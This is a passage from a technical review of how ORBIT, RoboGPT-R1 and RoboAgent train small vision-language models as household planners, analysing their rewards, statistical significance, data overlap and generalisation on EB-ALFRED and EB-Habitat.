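Wu and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that their offline reward is a sound substitute for the simulator's. They consider a model that maximises its expected reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from a reference model. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Let δ be the largest difference, over all possible plans, between the offline reward and the simulator's reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

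δ ≤ max{ 1 − m(m + 1)/(k(k + 1)), (k − 1)/(k + 1) }

where m is the smallest number of matching actions in any successful plan. The first term covers successful plans that the offline reward scores too low. The second covers failed plans that it scores too high, the worst case being a plan that matches everything except the last action.

They then show that the best model under one reward is within a certain distance of the best model under the other:

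distance ≤ √(δ/β)

The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to the same set of plans. It is at most 1.

In the towel example, a successful plan can differ from the expert's at the first action, so m = 0 and the limit on δ is 1, which excludes nothing when rewards are between 0 and 1. Even if every successful plan started with the expert's first three actions, the second term would still be 3/5 = 0.6. The bound on the distance is below 1, and so informative, only if β is larger than the limit on δ. But the KL coefficient in ORBIT's list of training settings is 0, and the bound grows without limit as β approaches 0.

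Wu and colleagues call β an "effective" coefficient and assume it is positive. This assumption has some basis, since small update steps can keep a model near its starting point without an explicit penalty, but Wu and colleagues don't estimate the size of β. The bound therefore provides no real assurance about ORBIT as they trained it. The bound also compares two models on the same prompt, so it is irrelevant to whether training in one prompt helps in another.

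### More data or a different objective

RFT gave the model new training data as well as a new objective. To separate their effects, Wu and colleagues trained a control model with two rounds of SFT, the second on the trajectories from the RFT stage. The table gives success rates in percent. The averages leave out Long Horizon, a subset on which the 2025 model scored 6%.

| Training | EB-ALFRED, average | EB-ALFRED, Base | EB-Habitat, average | EB-Habitat, Base |
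|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | 4 | 14.0 | 38 |
| RFT only | 14.4 | 22 | 17.6 | 40 |
| SFT only | 57.3 | 62.7 | 13.6 | 34 |
| RFT, then SFT | 59.2 | 72 | 11.4 | 30 |
| SFT, then more SFT | 66.8 | 71 | 11.6 | 22 |
| SFT, then RFT | 72.4 | 86 | 22.4 | 56 |

(For the SFT model's score on EB-Habitat Base, Wu and colleagues give 34% in one place and 30% in another. Only 34% fits their average.)

RFT raised the EB-ALFRED average by 15.1 points, and more SFT on the same trajectories raised it by 9.5. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came with the extra data, and the reinforcement objective accounts for the other 5.6 points.

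With 250 tasks, the standard error of that 5.6-point difference is about 4.1 points, so the difference would have to reach about 8 points to be significant. If the two models' results on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to 5.7 points, which the difference just misses. Wu and colleagues also trained the full method with five random seeds. The scores ranged from 71.8% to 73.6%, with a mean of 72.9% and a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so a lucky training run probably doesn't explain the difference. But all five runs were tested on the same tasks, so they don't show how the method would perform on new ones.

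RFT's advantage over more SFT is also very uneven. On Base, RFT reached 86% and the control 71%. On the other four subsets, the averages calculated from the published figures are 69% for RFT, about 66% for the control and 56% for SFT alone. So outside Base, the control achieved about three-quarters of RFT's improvement over SFT alone, and the remaining 3 points are well within the sampling error. If gains outside Base indicate generalisation, supervised training on these trajectories generalised almost as well as RFT.

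The control may also weaken the argument that reinforcement is the stage that helps the model cope with a change of prompt. Wu and colleagues don't describe the prompts in the control's second round of SFT. If they kept the RFT prompts and action names, then supervised training in one prompt also improved performance in another, at least within ALFRED.

The model trained with RFT but not SFT provides cleaner evidence on this point, because it had no training in the test's prompt. It completed 36 of the 250 EB-ALFRED tasks (14.4%), while the untuned model completed 5 (2%). Some of this gain may come from practice with the output format, but RFT probably also taught the model something about ALFRED's tasks. The untuned model could already write the format at least some of the time, since it completed 38% of EB-Habitat's Base tasks, which require the same kind of JSON. The effect of RFT was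 still small compared with that of SFT, which brought the model to 57.3%.

When SFT came after RFT, little of the benefit remained. The average outside Base was 56%, the same as with SFT alone.

Wu and colleagues also trained versions that predict only the next action. RFT raised their success on EB-ALFRED from 49.6% to 69.7%, a larger gain than with whole plans. With one action to compare, the accuracy reward can only be 0 or 1, so the gain does not depend on the formula for partial credit.

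Wu and colleagues reported much lower scores for the 2025 model: 1.7% before training, 21% after SFT and 35.6% after RFT, averaged over all six subsets. Without the Long Horizon subset, its final score would be 41.6%, still about 31 points below ORBIT's. RFT added 14.6 points in 2025 and 15.1 in 2026, so most of ORBIT's improvement over the earlier version came from a better supervised stage. If RFT had mainly fixed badly formatted answers, one might expect it to add less to the stronger SFT model. The similar gains are weak evidence against that explanation, though Wu and colleagues changed other things between the versions.

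One likely reason for the weak SFT result in 2025 is that the model trained on very little data. Wu and colleagues collected 4,245 samples, but their settings cap the dataset at 1,000. The training log fits this cap, since 0.142 samples per second for 21,112 seconds is about 3,000 samples, or three passes through 1,000. The 2026 log fits a single pass through all 8,839 samples.

ORBIT's 72.4% is higher than the scores Wu and colleagues list for the trained planners ERA (67.2%), WAP (61.2%) and VAGEN (52.8%), and for Claude-3.5-Sonnet (65.2%), which had no training for this test. Wu and colleagues chose the model from training step 450 and don't explain why. If they chose it by its EB-ALFRED score, the result is somewhat too high, for the same reason that validation scores misled some developers of earlier ALFRED agents.

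### Gains outside the Base subset

RFT improved results on every subset of EB-ALFRED, and Wu and colleagues conclude from this that it generalises strongly within the benchmark. The next table gives success rates in percent and the gain from RFT in percentage points.

| Subset | SFT | SFT, then RFT | Gain | Source of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 62.7 | 86 | 23.3 | plainly worded ALFRED tasks |
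| Complex Instruction | 62 | 82 | 20 | mostly Base tasks with new wording |
| Common Sense | 48 | 62 | 14 | mostly Base tasks with new wording |
| Visual Appearance | 62 | 72 | 10 | ALFRED tasks that mention colour or shape |
| Spatial Awareness | 52 | 60 | 8 | ALFRED tasks that mention positions |

This view has some support. The combined gain outside Base is 13 points on 200 tasks, which is too large to be due to chance, and nothing in the RFT data resembles Common Sense instructions such as "washed leafy green vegetable". A model that had only memorised the RFT sentences and plans would not have improved there.

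But the model had already seen those instructions, because SFT covered all the subsets and used the test's prompt. It could already have learned that the leafy green vegetable is the lettuce. If so, RFT could have raised the Common Sense score just by making the model better at putting washed lettuce in a refrigerator, without any new ability to interpret unusual wording. Limiting SFT to Base instructions would have made a much better test.

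The new wordings are also close to the training tasks. Only two of the other subsets are reworded Base tasks, although Wu and colleagues describe them all that way. According to *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), a study of action selection that also uses EB-ALFRED, the tasks in Visual Appearance and Spatial Awareness were taken directly from ALFRED because their instructions mention colours, shapes or positions. These two subsets had the smallest gains, averaging 9 points, compared with 17 for the two reworded subsets. Each subset has only 50 tasks, so the order could partly be chance, but it is consistent with the model having improved at Base tasks and carried that improvement over to other descriptions of the same tasks.

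The origin of those two subsets also casts doubt on the claim that RFT used only Base-type tasks. If ALFRED's validation instructions refer to colour and position, its other instructions presumably do too, and Wu and colleagues don't describe removing such instructions from the RFT data. They write in one passage that RFT used only the EB-ALFRED Base set, but they probably mean ordinary ALFRED instructions, since Base's 50 short tasks are far too few for 43,898 samples. Ordinary ALFRED instructions would include some like those in Visual Appearance and Spatial Awareness.

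Wu and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in the paper. They describe the gain on Base as significantly larger and the other gains as "relatively modest", attribute the difference to the RFT data, and call for more varied training tasks. This account fits the numbers better than a claim of strong generalisation.

### EB-Habitat and SpatialEval

EB-Habitat is a better test because neither stage used its tasks. SFT left the average almost unchanged, at 13.6% compared with 14.0% before training, and more SFT, the control, lowered it to 11.6%. RFT after the initial SFT raised it to 22.4%. The 8.8-point gain over SFT alone exceeds the 6.7 points needed for significance, and the lead over the control is larger still. Half of the 22 additional successes were on the Base subset. Performance was still weak compared with GPT-4o, which scored 53.6% on the same subsets.

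This result favours RFT over SFT more clearly than any result on EB-ALFRED. It also counts against a simple version of the format explanation, because SFT trained the model in a prompt nearly the same as EB-Habitat's and this did not help.

ORBIT's scores on the five EB-Habitat subsets are 56%, 8%, 18%, 16% and 14%, exactly the same as the 2025 model's. On EB-ALFRED, every score changed, with Base rising from 54% to 86%. Two different models are unlikely to match on all five EB-Habitat subsets by chance, so the most likely explanation is that the 2026 paper repeats the 2025 results. If so, the 22.4% average belongs to the earlier model, and comparing it with the new control mixes two training pipelines. In the 2025 paper's own comparison, the average over all six subsets rose from 12.3% after SFT to 20% after RFT.

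The gain also depended on details of the training. When Wu and colleagues removed the extra weight for later actions from the 2025 reward, success on EB-Habitat's Base subset was 36%. When they removed the prompt filter, it was 40%. Both are close to the untuned model's 38%, so the improvement to 56% appeared only with the full training method. On EB-ALFRED, removing the weights made almost no difference (35.0% compared with 35.6%). A general improvement in following instructions should be less sensitive to such details, although each version was run only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

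One of Wu and colleagues' examples suggests that a narrower skill, matching actions to their numbers, could raise the score. The task was to move a mug to the TV stand. The untuned model correctly planned to "place at the TV stand", but gave this action the number 51, which in EB-Habitat's list means placing the object at table 2. The simulator follows the number, so the attempt failed. The trained model made the same plan with the correct number, 52.

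Part of the format reward depends on pairing action numbers with the right names from the prompt, so RFT trains this skill directly. SFT may teach it less well. In the printed EB-ALFRED samples, putting down the held object is always action 133, so a model can memorise such numbers, which are wrong in EB-Habitat. The RFT prompt uses a different numbering. However, more SFT on the same trajectories did not help on EB-Habitat, so if that control used the RFT prompts, seeing a second numbering can't be the whole explanation. Counting mismatched numbers before and after RFT would show how much of the gain came from this skill and how much from better plans.

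Wu and colleagues also tested for overfitting with SpatialEval, a set of visual questions about maps, mazes and grids. Overall accuracy was 47.5% before training, 48.8% after SFT and 50.3% after RFT. Compared with SFT alone, RFT raised accuracy on maps (from 68.2% to 74.8%) and grids (from 52.4% to 60.5%), but accuracy on mazes fell from 32.8% to 26.0%, close to its level before any training.

This suggests that fine-tuning didn't cause forgetting, a common side effect, but it doesn't test the model on new instructions. SpatialEval doesn't require household plans, so a model that had learned only EB-ALFRED's format could keep its SpatialEval score just as well.

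### Overlap with the test and a missing comparison

The RFT data may overlap with the test too, because Wu and colleagues don't specify which part of ALFRED they used. If they used only the training set, the RFT data shares rooms with EB-ALFRED but no demonstrations. If they also used the validation set, from which EB-ALFRED's tasks come, RFT rewarded the model for reproducing expert plans for the test tasks. The number of samples doesn't show which they used, because the validation set is so small that including it would barely change the total.

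Comparing the identifiers in the RFT data with the validation list could settle whether the two overlap. The RFT example in both papers has the identifier "trial_T20190909_062150_965386", which is in ALFRED's own format for naming demonstrations. A Hugging Face dataset with the same title as the 2025 paper, poopoo3882's *Reinforced_Reasoning_for_Embodied_Planning*, is not enough for this, because it consists of 6,403 images without instructions or identifiers. The uploader's connection to Wu and colleagues is also unclear. Until someone makes the comparison, whether they overlap is unknown. The answer matters more for the claim that the gain from RFT reflects generalisation than for ORBIT's overall score, since SFT used test tasks in any case.

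Even without any overlap, the argument for decoupling the prompts would lack a direct test, because every RFT run in the two papers used the changed prompt. A direct test would be an RFT run on the same demonstrations, translated into EB-ALFRED's action names and placed in EB-ALFRED's prompt. If that model did worse than ORBIT on EB-Habitat, the change of prompt would explain part of ORBIT's performance there, whereas equal results would point to the reward or the demonstrations. RoboGPT-R1 reuses the 2025 data with a different reward, which helps with the separate question of how much depends on the reward.

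## RoboGPT-R1: swapping the data used for reinforcement

Every RFT run in ORBIT used the altered prompt, so its results can't show what reinforcement with the test's own prompt would have achieved. *RoboGPT-R1* came closer to testing this. It applied reinforcement to the same SFT model in two separate runs, one on EB-ALFRED's own prompts and the other mostly on prompts made from ALFRED demonstrations. The first run raised the EB-ALFRED score by 2.3 points and the second raised it by 13.3.

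If RFT mainly fitted the model to the test's prompt, one would expect the opposite order. However, the two datasets differ in much more than the prompt.

### Base data and Aug data

RoboGPT-R1 started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for ORBIT. The team calls its datasets Base and Aug. The Base dataset is used for training and is different from the Base subset, which is 50 of the test tasks.

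The Base data have over 5,000 samples. More than 4,000 are Gemini-2.0-flash's answers to EB-ALFRED tasks, and Wu and colleagues had collected these answers for their own supervised stage. The other 1,000 or so samples come from RoboVQA, a set of questions about robot tasks, and MATH-Vision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. The team added these so that the model would not lose its more general abilities.

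The Aug data have over 45,000 samples. More than 40,000 are the ALFRED demonstrations that Wu and colleagues used for RFT, which have different action names and plan lengths. The conference version of *RoboGPT-R1* also lists differences in visual appearance and task types. The remaining samples are the full set of planning samples from the Base data, included to prevent forgetting, so about one Aug sample in eleven has EB-ALFRED's own prompt.

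As in ORBIT, the supervised stage used tasks from the test itself, so the differences between runs are more useful than the absolute scores.

Both RFT runs lasted 80 steps, with 512 prompts per step and five sampled answers per prompt. Each run therefore used 40,960 prompts, slightly less than one pass through the Aug data but about eight passes through the Base data.

### Results of the swap

The table gives success rates on EB-ALFRED in percent.

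| Training | Average | Base subset | Common Sense | Complex Instruction | Visual Appearance | Spatial Awareness | Long Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.33 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| SFT on Aug | 6.00 | 14 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| SFT on Base | 42.00 | 48 | 44 | 58 | 38 | 38 | 26 |
| SFT on Base, RFT on Base | 44.33 | 56 | 56 | 54 | 32 | 36 | 32 |
| SFT on Base, RFT on Aug | 55.33 | 62 | 56 | 64 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

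The two RFT models differ by 11 points, or 33 tasks, which is more than the 8 points needed for significance when the results are treated as independent. RFT on the Base data gained only seven tasks over SFT, which could easily be chance. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so the differences could also partly reflect random variation between training runs.

Of the 33 extra tasks, 25 are in Visual Appearance, Spatial Awareness and Long Horizon. None are in Common Sense, the subset with the most unusual wording, where both models scored 56%. The model given RFT on the Base data had probably trained on some of the test's own Common Sense instructions, and the model given RFT on the Aug data matched its score with far less of that training. The tie therefore does not necessarily mean that the Aug data failed to help with new wording.

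The team concludes that data which differ somewhat from the test are essential in the reinforcement stage. There are several other explanations for the gap:

- **Repetition.** SFT had already gone through the Base data twice, and RFT then went through the same prompts about eight more times. Many of them may have stopped producing differences in reward for GRPO to learn from. An RFT run stopped after one pass might have scored better.
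- **Quantity.** The Aug data are about nine times larger. In ORBIT, RFT on a random fifth of the ALFRED samples, about 8,800, kept roughly half of the gain. So the amount of data matters, but a small set of ALFRED demonstrations might still have beaten the Base data.
- **Content.** Practice on ALFRED instructions that mention colours and positions could explain much of the advantage in Visual Appearance and Spatial Awareness without any wider ability to follow instructions.
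- **Quality of the stored plans.** The reward compares the model's plan with a stored one. In the Aug data most of these are expert plans that completed the task. In the Base data they are Gemini's, and Gemini-2.0-flash itself completes only 52.3% of EB-ALFRED. The team removed truncated and incomplete answers but doesn't mention removing failed attempts, so RFT on the Base data may have rewarded the model for copying plans that fail.

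The last of these could produce the observed pattern even if the different prompt had no benefit. The swap changed wording, variety, quantity and plan quality together, so it can't replace RFT on the same demonstrations in both prompts, a test that ORBIT also lacked.

The swap counts against the idea that RFT raises scores by fitting the model more closely to the test's prompt. RFT on the Base data had the most opportunity to do this but raised scores the least, probably because SFT had already taught the format. During RFT on the Aug data, the format part of the reward started at about 0.95 out of 1 and levelled off near 1 within about 20 steps, while the part for matching the expert's plan rose from 0.30 to 0.80.

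The improvement on Long Horizon tasks is also hard to explain by format alone. The score was 26% after SFT, and RFT raised it to 32% with the Base data and 50% with the Aug data. The expert plans in the Aug data are probably shorter than the plans these tasks need, because cleaning or heating takes a single action in ALFRED's notation, so the model could not have succeeded by copying them action by action. With 50 tasks, the rise from 26% to 50% is statistically significant, but the 18-point difference between the two RFT models is just below the 19 points needed for significance.

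### The 6% after SFT on the Aug data

After SFT on the Aug data, the model completed only 18 of the 300 tasks. *RoboGPT-R1* takes this as evidence that ALFRED's demonstrations don't transfer under supervised training, and that only the reinforcement stage can use them.

The Aug data contain the same EB-ALFRED samples that brought the other SFT model to 42%, so a lack of relevant examples can't be the cause. The other 40,000 samples must have interfered with what the model learned from the EB-ALFRED samples. They could have trained it to produce the wrong output while leaving its planning intact.

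A model that had learned ALFRED's actions might try to clean a ladle in one step, which EB-ALFRED doesn't allow. It might also use an action number from the wrong list. For example, action 30 is "goto fridge" in one of ORBIT's two prompts and "find a Spatula" in the other. The stored answers may also be a problem. In ORBIT's example, the expert's answer is a list of action names with no reasoning, action numbers or named fields. The team doesn't explain how it turned such lists into complete answers for SFT. If it used them unchanged, the model learned to write answers that EB-ALFRED's software probably can't read.

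Any of these would give a model a low score even if its plans were good. Counts of unreadable answers and invalid actions would help distinguish the explanations, as would a test on ALFRED prompts the model had not trained on. The team reports neither, so the 6% is poor evidence about planning ability.

The comparison with RFT is also uneven. RFT on the Aug data started from a model that already scored 42%, whereas SFT on the Aug data started from the untuned model. According to the published settings, SFT on the Aug data made about 5,600 updates, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.00001. RFT made about 320 updates at a tenth of that rate, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. RFT therefore had much less scope to overwrite the format learned from the Base data.

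A fairer test would run SFT on the Base data and then on the Aug data. ORBIT's control model was trained in roughly this way, and its second round of SFT raised the EB-ALFRED average from 57.3% to 66.8%. Supervised training can apparently use ALFRED's demonstrations once the model has learned the test's format, so the claim that only reinforcement can use them is too strong.

### The longest common subsequence

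ORBIT's prefix reward stops counting at the first difference between the model's plan and the expert's. The *RoboGPT-R1* team replaced it with one based on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of actions that occurs in both plans in the same order, with gaps allowed. If it contains k actions and the expert's plan has n, the reward is

R = k / n

In ORBIT's towel example, a plan that adds a trip to the garbage can before the expert's four actions would succeed but has a prefix reward of 0. The longest common subsequence contains all four expert actions, so the new reward is 4/4 = 1.

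The team also tried matching the plans position by position. This also gives 0 in this example, because the extra action shifts all the others by one place. The table compares the three rewards on several plans, with the position-by-position count divided by the length of the expert's plan.

| Model's plan | Prefix | Position by position | Subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| garbage can first, then the expert's four actions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
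| towel holder, then nothing useful | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| countertop instead of towel holder, then the expert's last three actions | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| the expert's first three actions only | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Unlike the prefix reward, the subsequence reward ranks the successful plan with the detour above the useless one. But it still doesn't measure whether a plan works. The plan that starts at the countertop succeeds only if there is a towel there, and the last plan never puts the towel in the garbage can, yet both score 0.75.

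Extra actions never lower this reward, because the formula ignores the length of the model's plan. The team warns that simple matching rewards can encourage long plans that overlap with the expert's by accident, but its formula has the same weakness. In EB-ALFRED an attempt ends after 30 steps, so enough padding would make the model fail some tasks. The team doesn't report plan lengths, so it is unclear whether padding became common.

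The full reward gives a weight of 0.8 to the subsequence and 0.2 to format. To compare the accuracy rewards, the team ran RFT on the Aug data with each of them and kept the rest of the training the same:

| Reward in RFT | Average | Base subset | Common Sense | Complex Instruction | Visual Appearance | Spatial Awareness | Long Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| position by position | 43.67 | 52 | 56 | 54 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
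| prefix | 48.33 | 62 | 52 | 58 | 46 | 38 | 34 |
| subsequence | 55.33 | 62 | 56 | 64 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The 7-point lead over the prefix reward is just short of significance in a test that treats the results as independent, but it would probably be significant in a paired test. The 11.7-point lead over position-by-position matching is clearly significant. All three models trained on the same prompts with the same format reward, so training on the format can't explain why their scores differ.

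These results also limit what can be concluded from the data swap. With position-by-position matching, RFT on the Aug data scored 43.67%, about the same as RFT on the Base data with the subsequence reward (44.33%). With the prefix reward, it scored only 4 points higher than that Base run, which is within the noise. The Aug data therefore helped much more with the subsequence reward than with the other two. The swap used only the subsequence reward, so it doesn't show how the Base data would do with the others.

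The team argues that the subsequence reward teaches a model to recover from its mistakes. This is doubtful, because the model writes its whole plan from one image and never sees the results of its actions during training. The reward merely gives it credit for correct steps after an error. In one failure the team describes, the agent puts a roll of toilet paper on the back of the toilet, then keeps finding and picking up that same roll instead of fetching a second. The team saw this kind of error more often in tasks with two or more identical objects, even though such tasks are one of ALFRED's seven types.

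Wu and colleagues checked action numbers against a predefined list, while the RoboGPT-R1 team varied the numbering between tasks and environments so that the model could not memorise it. The subsequence reward depends only on action names, and the format reward checks whether each name has the right number. Varying the numbers should reduce one kind of prompt coupling, since the model has to look up each number in the prompt. But the team didn't train a version with fixed numbers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

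### Worked examples in the prompt

EB-ALFRED's standard prompt contains up to ten worked examples. In preliminary experiments, the *RoboGPT-R1* team kept such examples in the SFT prompts and found that the model overfitted to them. Its score dropped significantly when the test prompt contained examples, which the team attributes to the model sticking rigidly to the answer templates it had seen. The team gives no figures and doesn't specify whether training and testing used the same examples.

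This is a direct report of overfitting to part of the prompt. In response, the team removed the examples from both training and testing, so the test prompt changed to match the training prompt. This also shortened the prompts from over 9,000 tokens to under 6,000. Varying the examples during SFT might have made the model less sensitive to them, but the team doesn't report trying that.

Models without special training depended heavily on examples in the prompt. The team tested six such models on EB-ALFRED, and all scored 0 without any examples. The table gives their average success rates, in percent, with one example and with ten.

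| Model | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.00 | 64.67 |
| GPT-4o | 34.33 | 51.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 24.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.00 | 43.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.67 | 1.33 |

(For GPT-4o-mini, the team's main comparison has 34.00% instead of 24.00%, and the claimed lead of 21 points over that model depends on the higher figure.)

The team describes models without examples as completely unable to plan in EB-ALFRED. But a single example raised GPT-4.1's score from 0 to 46%, and one example can hardly teach a model to plan household tasks. It much more likely showed GPT-4.1 how to write an answer that the software accepts, or how EB-ALFRED's actions fit together. All six models, including very capable ones, scored exactly zero without examples, which also suggests a shared problem with the interface.

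A low score before training is therefore poor evidence that a model can't plan. The untuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 1.33% on EB-ALFRED even with ten examples, but 34% on EB-Habitat's Base subset, so it can plan at least some simple tasks and write the plans in the required kind of JSON. The rise to 42% after SFT probably came partly from learning EB-ALFRED's conventions, but it may also partly reflect better planning, since larger models did far better with the same ten examples. The scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

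This problem affects the comparisons with general models but not the one between SFT and RFT, because the team tested both the SFT and RFT models without examples. The team gave the general models ten examples in the prompt, and considers this conservative because they score best that way. But its own planner had trained on thousands of answers to EB-ALFRED tasks, which is a much larger advantage.

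### EB-Habitat

Neither training stage used tasks from EB-Habitat, but the final model did better there than the untuned one. The table gives success rates in percent, with a larger untuned model for comparison.

| Model | Average | Base subset | Common Sense | Complex Instruction | Visual Appearance | Spatial Awareness | Long Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untuned | 14.67 | 34 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 14 | 4 |
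| RoboGPT-R1 | 22.00 | 64 | 8 | 18 | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untuned | 50.33 | 92 | 38 | 48 | 34 | 46 | 44 |

The average rose by 7.3 points, or 22 tasks, which is just statistically significant. Fifteen of those tasks are in the Base subset. On the other five subsets together, success rose from 10.8% to 13.6%, a difference that chance could easily explain. *RoboGPT-R1* concludes that its method substantially improves generalisation, but the evidence for this is limited to plainly worded tasks. Similarly, half of ORBIT's additional successes over SFT were in the Base subset.

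The comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-72B suggests that RoboGPT-R1 specialised in EB-ALFRED. RoboGPT-R1 beat the larger model on that test by 55.33% to 43.67%, but had less than half its success rate on EB-Habitat. If RoboGPT-R1 had become generally better at following household instructions, it should have kept more of its lead, even in an unfamiliar simulator. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had no training for either test, so its scores should depend less on EB-ALFRED's tasks and prompts.

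The untuned models also had ten examples in the prompt, whereas RoboGPT-R1 had none. If Qwen2.5-VL-3B needs examples as much on EB-Habitat as on EB-ALFRED, then training taught it at least the format that the examples would otherwise show. Since the two templates are so similar, the model could have carried this knowledge over from EB-ALFRED without planning any better.

The team doesn't report an EB-Habitat score after SFT alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from reinforcement. SFT left the EB-Habitat average almost unchanged in ORBIT, so RFT is plausibly responsible here too, though ORBIT used a larger model and different supervised data. The team also didn't run EB-Habitat on the model trained with RFT on the Base data, which would have shown whether the more varied data helped outside ALFRED.

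## RoboAgent, ERA and VAGEN: other ways of training for the same test

ORBIT and RoboGPT-R1 both used EB-ALFRED's own tasks in their supervised stage. A score is better evidence about new instructions when developers keep the test tasks out of training. Xu and colleagues kept all of them out by training RoboAgent only on ALFRED's training tasks. ERA's developers held out two of the six subsets. They also trained a second model with the method from VAGEN, another online reinforcement learning system, and the two models scored very differently on the held-out subsets.

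### RoboAgent's chain of capabilities

RoboAgent is a single model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, used with six kinds of prompt. One kind makes it the scheduler, which reads the instruction and a written history and decides what to call next. The other five make it carry out one basic capability each. For "Rinse off something for serving soup and move it to the table", the chain begins roughly like this:

1. Exploration guidance suggests where to look, such as on the countertop.
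2. Action decoding turns the suggestion into navigation actions.
3. Object grounding checks whether the object is in view and identifies it as a ladle.
4. Scene description gives the ladle's state and surroundings.
5. Action decoding turns the sub-task of picking it up into actions.
6. Experience summarisation records whether the actions worked.

The scheduler then starts again with the sink. The model never receives EB-ALFRED's standard prompt, but prompt coupling is still high. RoboAgent uses the same templates in training and testing, and much of the training data uses EB-ALFRED's action names.

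Xu and colleagues trained on about 15,000 human-written instructions and 6,000 made from ALFWorld's templates. They paired the human-written ones with plans that use EB-ALFRED's actions and the templated ones with plans that use ALFWorld's. They didn't test training on either kind alone, and the results would be hard to interpret because removing one kind of instruction would also remove a set of actions.

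The closest evidence comes from a second round of SFT with varied wording, such as "tall storage unit with doors" for "cabinet". This round raised the EB-ALFRED score from 62.0% to 64.7% and lowered the ALFWorld score from 44.8% to 41.8%. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to EB-ALFRED's freer language, which is plausible, but the changes amount to eight tasks on EB-ALFRED and four on ALFWorld.

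### What reinforcement added to RoboAgent

RoboAgent's training has three stages, and only the last uses reinforcement. The first is SFT on expert demonstrations, with the simulator supplying correct answers for each capability. In the second, the model attempts the training tasks, and a program corrects its answers for another round of SFT. This teaches it what to do after its own mistakes.

The third stage trains only the scheduler, with an offline reward. The algorithm, Expert-Induced Policy Optimization, scores a response a in state s by

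A(s, a) = R(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

where R is 1 if the response completes a sub-task, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. V is what an expert would still earn, 1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ with n sub-tasks left. Like GRPO, the algorithm then subtracts the average of the group.

No simulator runs in this stage, so Xu and colleagues assume that a response matching the expert's completes the next sub-task and that any other response achieves nothing. A match scores 0 and a mismatch scores −(1 − γⁿ), where n is the number of sub-tasks left. If γ were 0.9, a mismatch would score −0.41 with five sub-tasks left and −0.10 with one left. As in ORBIT, the model is rewarded for agreeing with an expert, but this reward puts more weight on the early parts of long tasks.

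The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training | ALFWorld, with images | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert demonstrations | 44.8 | 62.0 |
| then SFT on corrected attempts | 73.1 | 64.3 |
| then RFT on expert sequences | 71.6 | 64.7 |
| or RFT with varied wording | 74.6 | 65.7 |
| or RFT with varied wording and synthetic tasks | 77.6 | 67.0 |

The best version of RFT solved eight more EB-ALFRED tasks and six more ALFWorld tasks, but chance could explain either gain. RFT on the expert sequences alone made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model having already learned that data so well that its answers hardly varied. The same may have happened in RoboGPT-R1's RFT on the Base data.

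In the first row, RoboAgent's SFT on ALFRED's demonstrations reached 62% without any test tasks, whereas RoboGPT-R1's SFT of the same base model, on a mixture dominated by ALFRED demonstrations, reached 6%. RoboAgent has a different design and richer supervision, but its demonstrations were also in EB-ALFRED's actions. The comparison supports the view that mismatched actions and formats caused much of RoboGPT-R1's low score. RoboAgent's result is also strong evidence against the claim that only reinforcement can make use of ALFRED's demonstrations.

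The synthetic tasks combine ALFRED's seven types into 20 new ones, such as taking one hot and one cold tomato to a side table. This is a sensible way to stop a planner from relying on seven patterns. However, neither test contains such combinations, so the scores don't show whether RoboAgent learned to handle them.

### New rooms in one test, new wording in the other

Xu and colleagues state that their evaluation requires generalisation to "unseen scenes and novel instructions", because none of the test tasks were in training. In their supplement, however, they report that EB-ALFRED tests only in rooms that occur in training. The claim about new rooms therefore rests on ALFWorld, where RoboAgent's score of 77.6% corresponds to 104 of the 134 tasks in unseen rooms. But ALFWorld's instructions come from templates that RoboAgent had trained on. Neither test combines new rooms with new wording,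 so each covers only half of the claim.

In ALFWorld's text version, RoboAgent scored 92.1% in familiar rooms and 94.0% in new ones, so new rooms seem to cause little difficulty when the model gets a written list of what is there. Its score dropped to 77.6% with images, which suggests that recognising objects is the harder part.

EB-ALFRED's Common Sense subset is the best test of new wording, and it was RoboAgent's worst. RoboAgent scored 48% there, against 72% on Base, 64% on Complex Instruction, 60% on Spatial Awareness, 78% on Visual Appearance and 80% on Long Horizon. Its 24-point gap between Base and Common Sense is significant, and larger than GPT-4o's 10-point gap. When asked to carry "something absorbent" to the bathtub, RoboAgent chose a soap bottle instead of a towel. Xu and colleagues attribute about 18% of all its EB-ALFRED failures to the scheduler misreading the instruction,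 and about half to errors in finding or identifying the object, which include misunderstood descriptions.

RoboAgent scored 22.3% on EB-Habitat, almost the same as RoboGPT-R1's 22.0%. Xu and colleagues had first adapted the program by hand, replacing the action descriptions, switching off scene description, and making object grounding report any object named in EB-Habitat's list as found without using the image. They attribute most of the remaining difficulty to the unfamiliar graphics and objects, but they had already bypassed much of the vision, so other differences probably matter too.

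They made similar changes for LoTa-WAH, a text benchmark in the VirtualHome simulator. RoboAgent met 22.1% of the goal conditions there, compared with 10.4% for LLaMA-30B and 37.4% for GPT-4. Neither transfer result comes with a score from before RFT, so we can't tell from them what reinforcement contributed.

### ERA and its two held-out subsets

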